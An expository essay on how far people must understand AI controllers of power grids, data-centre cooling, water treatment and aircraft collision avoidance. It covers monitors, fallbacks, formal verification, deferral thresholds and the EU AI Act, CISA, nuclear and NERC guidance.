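Some infrastructure software acts immediately, without a dispatcher's approval. Explaining each action then does little for the dispatcher, who can only read the explanation afterwards. If the software makes a decision every 15 minutes, a supervisor would need eight hours a day to study each one for five minutes, which would defeat the purpose of automating the work.

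The need to understand the model therefore moves to its designers, certifiers and investigators, and to the supervisors who watch hundreds of actions and have to notice when the pattern is wrong. Most of them have far more time than a dispatcher, but designers and certifiers have to imagine situations that a dispatcher would see directly.

### The case for more interpretability and the case for less

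In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argue against a fully autonomous grid. The team, from the French grid operator RTE, thinks that running a grid requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability, which only people can reasonably provide today. They also warn that operators who rely on automation may lose their expertise, which could be catastrophic when the automation fails.

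Without an operator, no one catches the model's mistakes before they take effect. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes a year and a dispatcher would have caught 40 of them. Once the model acts alone, all 100 take effect unless its designers find and fix the causes of those 40. The designers therefore need to understand the model better than before. The review of the medical debate discussed earlier likewise found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously.

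The first argument against requiring explanations when a model acts alone is that nobody is there to read them. EASA's guidance requires no end-user explanation at its highest level of automation, 3B, because there is no end user. An explanation also can't stop a wrong action that takes effect within a second, but a fixed limit on what the model can do can. If the model's job is narrow enough, engineers can test it in most of the situations it will encounter, and can sometimes prove that it will never do certain things.

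Both arguments can be right, because the first is mainly about designers, certifiers and investigators, and the second is about operators. They conflict over whether tests, limits and proofs can replace a designer's understanding of the model. Whether they can depends on whether people can say in advance what the software must never do. A rule that a room must never get hotter than 30 °C is easy to state and enforce. Somebody has to understand why the model chooses its actions when the rule is hard to state and enforce, such as never making the grid harder to manage this evening.

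Three systems show how this works out in practice:

| | Swissgrid's Optimizer | Google's cooling system | Neural version of ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | How much balancing energy to buy | How to cool a data centre | Which way an aircraft should turn |
| How often | For each 15-minute period | Every 5 minutes | Every second |
| Main protection against mistakes | A faster reserve | Fixed limits | Proofs and tests before use |
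| Status | In operation since 2025 | In operation by 2018 | Research prototype |

### Swissgrid's Optimizer

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, has to keep generation and consumption equal at all times. It corrects any imbalance with two main kinds of reserve. One responds automatically within seconds but is expensive. The other is slower and cheaper, but Swissgrid has to order it in advance in 15-minute blocks. If the grid will be 200 megawatts short and Swissgrid orders 150, the fast reserve has to supply the other 50, and if Swissgrid orders 250, the fast reserve has to absorb the extra 50. The Optimizer forecasts the imbalance up to two hours ahead and chooses the cheapest combination of reserves. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the Optimizer uses the slower reserve first and keeps the fast one for critical situations.

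The first version of Swissgrid's tool, which went live in May 2024, only gave advice. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, reports that operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much of their time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the tool into an autopilot that activates reserves itself.

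By November 2025 the autopilot was making 96 percent of activations, according to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a presentation to its market partners. Its average forecast error was 51 megawatts, compared with 81 for the operators, and projected annual costs were €198 million instead of €256 million. The software may be only part of the reason for the lower costs, since Swissgrid (2026) attributes a fall in activations to better solar forecasts as well as to the AI tool.

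Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check and categorise the autopilot's results. Swissgrid's plans to support them include real-time dashboards, a weekly performance newsletter, joint training and a direct way to report problems. These measures help operators judge how well the autopilot works over time, but none of them explains an individual activation.

Such explanations could even mislead a supervisor who didn't know the autopilot's objective. The autopilot orders more of the slow reserve than operators did, which Swissgrid calls the "riskier" path. This policy saves money overall because use of the fast reserve fell by more than a quarter, but the autopilot has to reverse part of an order more often. These counter-activations rose by about a tenth, and each one looks like a mistake. A supervisor therefore has to understand the objective and judge the autopilot over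 many decisions.

### When the market changed

On 1 January 2026 Switzerland changed how it charges electricity companies for imbalances. The old rule penalised a company for any imbalance, even one that helped the grid. The new rule rewards companies whose imbalance offsets the national one, so traders now try to correct shortages too. Suppose the grid is heading for a shortage of 200 megawatts. If the autopilot orders 200 and traders supply another 80, the grid has a surplus of 80.

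Swissgrid's developers foresaw this problem. Their model needed two years of past data, all recorded under the old rule, and could not predict how companies would behave under the new one. Neither a test on past data nor a list of the inputs behind each forecast would have revealed the problem. The developers found it, without needing to interpret the model's weights, because they knew where the data came from and why companies had behaved as they did.

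The shift made the imbalance smaller but harder to predict. Swissgrid's *Active Balancing Meeting* (2026) reports that imbalances above 500 megawatts occurred 10 times between January and April 2026, compared with 179 times in the same months of 2025. But the imbalance switched between shortage and surplus 23.5 times a day instead of 19.7, and the correlation between its successive values fell from 0.85 to 0.72.

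To prepare for the new rule, the developers wrote software that automatically selects the most accurate forecasting model, built a model that can specialise in particular data, and made the optimisation account for risk so that the fast reserve has to make fewer large corrections. Traders' positions cause unpredictable imbalances of more than 150 megawatts every week. Swissgrid also wants data on these positions, because retraining cannot fully make up for a missing input.

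### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's cooling system also moved from advice to control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a recommendation tool that DeepMind and Google built in 2016. Operators learned from it, for example that spreading the load across more equipment saves energy. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the operators asked whether the software could do it.

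In the later version, neural networks receive readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The software estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence. It then checks the best remaining action against the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system checks the action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. If the software violates a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can switch to the rule-based controls at any time.

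The fixed limits matter more than the confidence filter because there are billions of possible actions. If the filter wrongly passed one bad action in a million, a thousand out of a billion bad actions would still get through. The software then selects the action with the best predicted result, which favours actions whose benefits it has overestimated. A temperature limit works regardless of the software's confidence estimates.

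Limits also reduce the benefits of automation. The designers restricted the software to a narrow range of conditions and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Even so, the savings grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months. The software also surprised operators by using winter weather to produce colder water than normal. They didn't need to predict this, because the limits applied to it as well.

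These figures come from the companies that built the system, and mistakes in cooling are relatively easy to recover from. A room usually warms slowly enough for the backup controls to take over, and the dangerous outcomes are easy to express as limits on a few measurements. A model that switches power lines has neither advantage, because an overload can spread quickly and the effect of each action depends on the rest of the grid.

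### Operating domain, monitor and fallback

Engineers can build similar protection around a model in three steps. Suppose a neural network sets the dose of coagulant in a water plant.

1. **Declare the operating domain.** The designers state the conditions in which they have shown the network to work, for example cloudiness between 0 and 5 units and water between 4 and 25 °C.
2. **Add a run-time monitor.** A separate, simple program checks that every reading is within the domain, that every proposed dose is between 1 and 12 milligrams per litre, and that the dose doesn't jump too much between readings.
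3. **Provide a fallback controller.** If a check fails, a simple rule takes over, such as a dose proportional to cloudiness. It may waste chemicals, but engineers know that it is safe.

In this arrangement, the monitor and the fallback, rather than the network, need to be transparent, and both are short enough for an engineer to read in full. Rudin's preference for readable models is much easier to satisfy here, because the fallback has to be safe but doesn't have to be as accurate as the network.

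Each step has its own weakness. The domain can include only conditions that somebody thought of, and a list of temperatures and loads would not have covered Switzerland's new price rule. The monitor misses a wrong dose that is within the limits. The fallback has to work in whatever situation the network has created. Suppose the network is wrong once in 1,000 hours, the monitor catches 90 percent of these errors, and the fallback fails in 5 percent of the cases it receives. Harm then occurs about once in 6,900 hours, compared with once in 10,000 if the fallback always worked.

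In one example from power-grid research, the roles are partly reversed. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes software that won a 2022 competition for controlling a simulated grid. A simple monitor checks the most heavily loaded line, and the learned controller runs only when that line is close to its limit. Otherwise, a simple rule returns the substations to their normal arrangement if necessary. This makes most of the grid's operation easy to understand, but a controller that nobody can interpret is in charge during the most dangerous moments.

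### How a formal proof works

A formal proof can cover every input in the operating domain, including those that nobody has tested. Suppose the coagulant network computes

dose = 2 + 3 × max(0, x − 1) − 2 × max(0, x − 3)

where x is the cloudiness, from 0 to 5. An engineer wants to prove that the dose never exceeds 12. A quick attempt finds the largest value of each part separately. The second part is at most 12 and the third can't raise the dose, so the dose is at most 14. This is true but doesn't settle the question.

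The next step is to split the problem at x = 3, where the network bends. If x is at most 3, the third part is zero and the dose is at most 2 + 6 = 8. If x is above 3, the formula simplifies to x + 5, which is at most 10. The dose is below 12 in both cases, so the proof is complete.

Each "max" doubles the number of possible cases. A network with 300 of them could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. Verification programs avoid checking most of them by ruling out large groups at once, much as the search for the best short rule list does.

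### What verification showed about ACAS Xu

Aircraft collision avoidance is the last layer of protection after flight planning and air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that the current system, TCAS, consists of many if-then rules. A designer can understand each rule and still find it hard to predict how changing one will affect collision risk and false alarms, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

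Its successor, ACAS X, instead uses dynamic programming to calculate the best advice for each situation. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its table of advice for horizontal turns takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for typical aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. The networks output either "clear of conflict" (no turn) or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

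*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verification program of the same name and tested it on these networks. One property it proved is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This held for all 42 networks to which the property applied. Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those simulations could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

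The exact conditions are much narrower than that description suggests. The other aircraft must be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and the two must be approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, which puts them less than a second apart. In that time, even the strongest turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways, and researchers count anything within 500 feet horizontally as a near collision. The proof therefore rules out an absurd answer only when it is too late for any answer to help much.

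The program ran out of time on one of the other properties. On another, it found a case where the network contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to fix this by retraining. The program also rounds numbers in its calculations, so its proofs are not fully guaranteed to be correct. Verification has become faster since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gave programs about two minutes for each ACAS Xu check, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days.

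Speed doesn't solve the larger problem that a property can hold for each piece of advice but not for the whole flight. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from near collisions and worked backwards to see whether aircraft following the networks' advice could have reached them from a safe distance. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flies straight. Within a minute they found near collisions. In one, a faster aircraft approached from behind, and the network's advice turned its aircraft back into the faster one's path.

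They did prove the system safe in a smaller operating domain. Under the same ideal assumptions, no near collision can occur if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system first rounds its inputs to a fixed grid. In the original system, they found a near collision at 964 feet per second. Random simulation would probably have missed it. When the two aircraft started at different heights, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged only 0.07 near collisions per batch.

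Another approach is to store corrections for the network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared simplified collision-avoidance networks with the original tables at every grid point. Wherever a network was wrong, they saved the right answer in a small table that the system checks first. The best designs needed corrections for at most 3 percent of the points. The combined system is correct at every grid point, but aircraft also fly between these points.

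This solution requires a complete table of right answers. The system counts as correct if it agrees with the table, so someone must still show that the table itself keeps aircraft apart. Grid operators have no such table for switching actions or balancing energy, and nobody can write one for tomorrow's demand.

### When a model should call a person

A model doesn't have to act alone every time. If p is the probability that its action is wrong, L the loss from a wrong action and c the cost of calling a person, it should act alone only if

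p × L < c

If an error causes a loss of 1,000 and calling a person costs 20, the model should act alone only when the probability of error is below 20 / 1,000, or 2 percent. It acts alone if it estimates a 1 percent probability. If that estimate is correct, the expected loss is 10. But if the true probability is 5 percent, the expected loss is 50, more than the 20 it would have cost to call a person.

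The rule assumes that the person always makes the right decision. If the person would be wrong 1 percent of the time, calling them costs 20 + 10 = 30 on average, and the threshold rises to 3 percent. It would rise further if operators lost skill through lack of practice, so a utility could give the software more authority because its staff had become worse at the job.

Good calibration on average is not enough, as with the prediction intervals that failed in stressed hours. If the reported 1 percent is right overall but the true figure in storms is 5 percent, the model never calls a person during a storm, although it should do so in every one.

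The loss from a wrong action also determines whether a good record is enough evidence. If a model makes 149 decisions without a mistake, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 2 percent. At one decision every 15 minutes, that takes a day and a half. If a wrong action costs 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls from 2 percent to 0.002 percent, and they would need about 150,000 decisions without a mistake, which would take more than four years. Both figures assume that conditions stay the same. Where a single mistake could be disastrous, a utility therefore needs limits, proofs or a good understanding of the model before the model has a long record.

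### A competition that rewarded timely warnings

Calling a person helps only if the call comes early enough. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that RTE and its partners ran in 2021 to test this. Software had to run a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The software could also raise an alarm and name which of three regions it predicted trouble in.

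When the grid failed, an alarm counted only if the software had raised it between 10 minutes and an hour beforehand. The ideal was 35 minutes, enough for an operator to study the problem. An alarm that named the wrong region lost a third of the points. Failing without a valid alarm brought a penalty of 200 points, while the maximum score was 100. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each program an "attention budget" of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled by 1.5 units a day. Alarms made up 30 percent of the total score, and running the grid cheaply made up the rest.

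The winner and the runner-up each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. The winner's other three alarms came too late, often because a major line had just been disconnected. The published scores also suggest that four of its five valid alarms named the wrong region, so an operator would have known that trouble was coming but looked in the wrong place.

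The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, so only about one in 16 was a valid warning of a failure. Some of the others may have been reasonable, since the software could have solved the problem itself after raising the alarm, but an operator would still have had to respond. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither program was trustworthy enough yet. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that none of the winners appears to have published a paper, which also makes it hard to learn from their methods.

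In a separate experiment, the organisers attached simple alarm rules to two controllers, a passive one that did nothing and an active one that corrected overloads. Both controllers eventually failed in all 24 test periods. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 periods for the passive controller but only 10 for the active one. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, increased these figures to 21 and 13.

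The passive controller's failures were easier to predict because an overload nearly always led to one. The active controller resolved many overloads itself, so a simple rule based on overloads raised false alarms and missed failures with more complicated causes. A utility that improves its control software may therefore also need a better warning system, because simple rules are least likely to catch the failures that remain.

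## What laws and official guidance require

A utility may choose to add monitors, fallbacks and warning systems, but in Europe the AI Act of 2024 can make some safeguards compulsory. Most of its detailed requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and many of the forecasting and recommendation tools described so far probably fall outside that class.

### Which systems count as high-risk

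Point 2 of the Act's Annex III classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not cover railways or air traffic control. AI in those two fields can still be high-risk under EU product-safety law, but few of the Act's articles then apply directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the articles that do, and it leaves out those on transparency, oversight and accuracy. Requirements on these subjects have to come from each sector's own rules, which in aviation are EASA's.

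The Omnibus also clarified that a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. A system used only for efficiency, convenience or other aims unrelated to safety doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

In May 2026, two months before the Omnibus became law, the Commission had published its own interpretation, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a safety component in infrastructure has to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly. Systems that only inform, support or optimise are excluded. The examples show how much this leaves out:

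| System | High-risk? | Commission's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecast of grid imbalances every 15 minutes, supervised by a person | No | No direct link to harm |
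| Warning of a likely power cut, sent to the control room | No | One precaution among several |
| Prediction of maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |

By this reasoning, a solar forecast is outside the class. A tool like GridOptions probably is too, because operators choose among its plans and check them separately.

The draft is hard to apply to some systems. Its examples classify software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but exclude it when it flags anomalies for an operator to check. A single product could easily do both. Similarly, the draft counts detecting when equipment needs maintenance to avoid physical harm as a safety function, but it excludes the pipeline example.

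It is also unclear how an operator's involvement affects a system's classification. The Commission states that human involvement can't change what a system is for, so adding a person isn't enough to remove a system from the high-risk class. Yet the Commission excludes the power-cut warning partly because the software doesn't act by itself and only gives the control room more options.

The rules are least clear about systems that weren't designed for safety but could cause harm if they failed. Suppose a European water plant used a neural network to set its coagulant dose, as the plant in Hwaseong does. The developer could describe its purpose as saving chemicals, which would make it an optimisation tool. But a badly wrong dose could make the water unsafe, and under the Omnibus that would make the network a safety component. Under the draft guidelines, an assessor should also consider whether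 a backup system could prevent the harm, so a plant with an independent alarm that stops unsafe water from reaching customers would have a better case for exclusion.

The forecast of grid imbalances raises the same problem. The Commission accepts that a forecasting error could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but finds the link to harm too indirect. The wording of the Omnibus could support the opposite conclusion, because a long power cut endangers people who depend on medical equipment at home. The final guidelines will need to explain how direct the danger has to be.

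The Commission also interprets point 2 as making a system high-risk only if the organisation using it has been officially identified as critical by a member state. The same software could therefore be covered at a large water company but not at a small one. Developers may not know which of their customers have been identified as critical, because the Commission doesn't require those organisations to reveal their status. A critical organisation can instead require compliance in its purchase contract without giving the reason.

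### What Articles 13 to 15 demand

The Omnibus left Articles 13, 14 and 15 unchanged. Together they determine how much people must be able to understand about a high-risk system.

**Article 13** concerns what the developer tells the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The system's operation must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer also has to supply instructions that cover, among other things:

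- the system's purpose and its tested accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks
- where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output
- the measures that allow people to oversee it

The second item would have helped in the heatwave example. The developer would know that the demand model had been trained on no day above 38 °C and that its accuracy at 43 °C was untested, and should warn the control room about this in the instructions. An operator could then distrust the narrow interval without studying the formula.

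Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people who oversee it while it runs can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system in a safe state, and they must remain aware of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so an overseer of a simple alarm needs less than an overseer of a dosing controller. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

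These abilities are hard to provide in practice. Experienced professionals sometimes follow wrong advice even when they can see an uncertainty score, so a training slide about automation bias may satisfy the wording of the requirement without changing anyone's decisions. The value of being able to stop a system also depends on what happens next. If a dispatcher switches off a balancing autopilot after a year of hardly ever balancing the grid by hand, keeping the grid safe depends on skills that may have faded.

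Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the developer must state in the instructions what that level is and which measures were used. The article doesn't specify the measures, and some can rank a useless system above a useful one. Suppose a water company tests two fault detectors on 10,000 daily pump checks, 100 of which came shortly before a real failure. The first detector never raises an alarm, so it is right 99 percent of the time. The second catches 80 of the failures but raises 200 false alarms, so it is wrong in 220 cases and right 97.8 percent of the time. A developer would inform the company much better by declaring the share of failures caught and the number of false alarms.

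Article 15 doesn't require a probability or an interval with each output. A declared accuracy describes how a system performed across many cases, but a dispatcher needs to know how far to trust a particular recommendation. A developer could comply by declaring a single annual accuracy figure, even if the system were far less accurate in storms. Article 13 would require the developer to disclose that weakness if it was known or foreseeable.

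The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. It specifies the minimum contents of these logs for some biometric systems, but not for infrastructure systems. An investigator could therefore find a complete record of what a controller did but not the sensor readings needed to rerun the case.

### Does the Act require a transparent model?

None of the three articles mentions transparent models in the sense used here. Whether they require such models indirectly depends on how strictly one reads the word "interpret."

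Article 14 calls for overseers to interpret the output correctly, but an overseer who relied on an unfaithful explanation, such as the tree distilled from the grid controller, would sometimes get it wrong. On a strict reading, a developer who can't show that an explanation is faithful should therefore use a model that people can read. The law's purpose gives this reading some support, because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview cites the difficulty of finding out why an AI system made a decision as a reason for having rules.

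On a more lenient reading, the articles concern the output and the system's limits, which an operator can understand without knowing how the model calculates. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools and methods available, which suggests that not every model has to be readable without them. Article 13 covers a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems won't have that ability.

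The lenient reading fits the text better. Under it, a neural weather ensemble could plausibly comply if its developer supplied well-tested probabilities, described where they become unreliable and trained control room staff to use them. The case for a tool that displayed only "open the switch at the north substation" would be much weaker, because the dispatcher would have no basis for interpreting that output or deciding to reject it.

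A transparent model wouldn't automatically comply either, because its developer would still have to disclose limitations like the one in the heatwave example. The requirements don't apply yet, so no court has decided between the two readings.

### Why Article 86 leaves out infrastructure

Article 86, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions involving high-risk systems, but it expressly excludes the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. The right applies when a deployer relies on a system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

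The Act doesn't give a reason for the exclusion, but two are plausible. First, the right was designed for decisions about individuals, such as refusing someone a loan or a job, whereas a dispatcher who opens a switch is making a decision about the grid. Second, that decision may affect a hundred thousand people slightly, and explaining it to each of them would take a great deal of work and tell them little about themselves.

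The other likely reason is security, since an account of why software selected one substation for protection and not another could show an attacker where the grid is weak. The 2024 Act is cautious about infrastructure in other provisions too. It requires developers to register these systems nationally instead of in the main EU database, and it exempts the systems' users from assessing the effects on fundamental rights.

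Neither reason covers every case. Suppose a grid company has to cut power to some districts during a shortage, and software chooses which ones. A resident who depends on a ventilator at home is affected as seriously as someone refused a loan, and could reasonably want to know whether the software took such residents into account. The company could answer that without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Article 86 doesn't require it to answer, although other laws might give the resident a way to ask.

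The exclusion has no effect on operators, whose access to information comes from Articles 13 and 14.

### Later dates and missing standards

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including grids and water, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety law. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament and Council say the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not in place on time.

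If a developer has lawfully put at least one unit of a system into service before the deadline, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A control room could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that was never subject to Articles 13 to 15. AEMO retrains its reserve model every quarter, and a European company that did the same would need to know whether new weights alone count as a significant change and bring the system under the rules.

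The guidelines on classification are still a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the consultation on them ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them.

Harmonised standards matter more to engineers. If a developer follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities assume that the system meets the corresponding requirements unless there is evidence against it (the "presumption of conformity"). The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard, on how developers manage quality, and the rest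 were still in development.

The missing standards include those most relevant to interpretability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists transparency, human oversight and accuracy among the subjects on which it requested standards. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia described an early draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. By May 2026, the title of the corresponding draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), mentioned only logging of the three. Logging is the easiest of them to standardise, because an engineer can check whether a file contains a reading more easily than whether an operator has understood a limitation.

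The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, because whoever writes the standards will decide much of what phrases like "sufficiently transparent" mean in practice.

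The lack of standards is especially important for infrastructure because developers will assess their own systems. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. Until the standards arrive, the developer of a dosing controller has to decide what adequate transparency means and whether the controller has it.

### Joint guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology with seven partner agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The voluntary guidance is for companies that run infrastructure, not for AI developers.

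The agencies list lack of explainability as a risk in its own right. Engineers who can't tell how a model reached a decision find it harder to diagnose and correct faults or audit the system. The agencies expect this to lengthen recovery times, reduce availability and create risks to physical safety.

The guidance recommends that operators request outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached its decision, and that they explore interpretable models where possible. But it describes the adequacy of current explanation techniques for operational technology as an open question, and the evidence on unfaithful explanations justifies that doubt. A company that only requested documentation could end up with fluent but untested explanations.

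Much of the guidance doesn't depend on explanations, so it would work with a model that nobody can interpret. The agencies suggest training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They want companies to log inputs and outputs, set limits on safe behaviour and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. These measures resemble the monitor and fallback described for the water plant.

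The guidance's strongest warning is about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies' reason is that a language model can invent a plausible but false answer. Research on the reasons models give for their answers adds to this concern, because those reasons sometimes leave out what influenced the answer. The agencies still expect language models to be useful, mainly in business systems, for example to analyse data exported from the plant.

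The agencies ask companies to understand when a system can fail, how many false alarms and missed events to expect, and how false alarms compare with the underlying rate of real events. For the second pump detector, this would show that only 80 of its 280 alarms were real, or about two in seven. A maintenance planner can use that figure directly, whereas "97.8 percent accurate" would suggest that nearly every alarm deserves a visit. But the guidance, like Article 15, calls for rates across many cases, not a calibrated probability with each alarm.

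### Nuclear plants and the North American grid

The Commission's draft excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production from point 2 because separate laws cover nuclear power. Point 2 could still cover AI in the ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear plant. Nuclear regulators therefore have more influence over how much people must understand about AI in nuclear plants.

The Canadian, British and US regulators set out a shared position in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They recommend managing an AI system according to the consequences of its failure, and discuss human factors and how to integrate AI into existing plant systems, manage it over its lifetime and build a safety case for it. The paper offers principles and creates no new requirements, so it doesn't set a minimum level of explainability or a format for reporting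 uncertainty. A developer would have to justify its choices on both in the safety case, and could use the York template to organise the part about interpretability.

This approach suits nuclear power, where regulators already examine detailed arguments for each plant. It also lets them demand much more of a model that controls a pump than of one that sorts inspection photographs. But two developers could propose very different amounts of explanation for similar systems, and the regulator would have no common measure for comparing them. The US regulator's 2023 strategic plan for AI adds a scale of autonomy that resembles EASA's levels, from software that assists a person's decision to software that decides without human involvement.

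NERC, which sets binding reliability standards for the power grid in the United States and much of Canada, regulates the people who use a tool and the procedures they follow. Its standards require certified operators in grid control rooms. Its standard on real-time monitoring requires transmission operators to have criteria for judging the quality of the data and analysis they rely on, to have a way to deal with problems, and to show control-room staff how good the data are.

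That standard isn't specific to machine learning and doesn't require anyone to understand a model. But its approach is useful because an operator who is warned that a measurement is unreliable can discount everything calculated from it. Applying the same approach to forecasts would mean warning operators when recent outcomes had fallen outside a model's forecast intervals too often. A grid company could do this with its existing records, whether or not the model was transparent.

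### How the texts compare

| Text | Who must understand what | Uncertainty | How a company could show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Overseers must understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Declared accuracy for the whole system | The developer's own assessment, with standards to follow |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Operators and engineers should be able to understand and check outputs | Expected rates of false alarms and missed events | No formal test, because it is voluntary |
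| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | Depends on the consequences of failure | No fixed format | A safety case for each system |
| NERC's monitoring standard | Control-room staff must know the quality of their data | Quality of data, not of forecasts | Documented procedures and records |

None of the four requires a transparent model, but they differ more in whom they hold responsible. The AI Act assigns most of the work to the developer, while the joint guidance and NERC's standard assign it to the company that runs the infrastructure. The developer knows the training data but may never have seen the control room, and the company may not know what the model learned from. Neither can judge alone whether a dispatcher understands a tool well enough, so a purchase contract that requires both to take part in a simulator test would be more useful than documentation from either.

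A company could use a simple test to check whether an operator understands a demand model's limits. It could present 20 situations, half of them outside the conditions for which the developer has shown the model to work, and ask in which ones the operator would rely on it. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. The results would give an authority something more definite to examine than a statement that the instructions are clear, though they wouldn't show that the operator makes good decisions under pressure.

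None of the four sources requires a system to give a calibrated estimate of uncertainty with each output. This is surprising because an inspector could check calibration against past records without deciding what "interpret" means. EASA comes closer by expecting some systems to indicate their confidence, and NIST's voluntary principles call for systems that detect when they are operating outside their limits, but neither requires calibration. A utility that wants it will have to write it into the contract, with separate targets for ordinary hours and for hours when its network is under stress.
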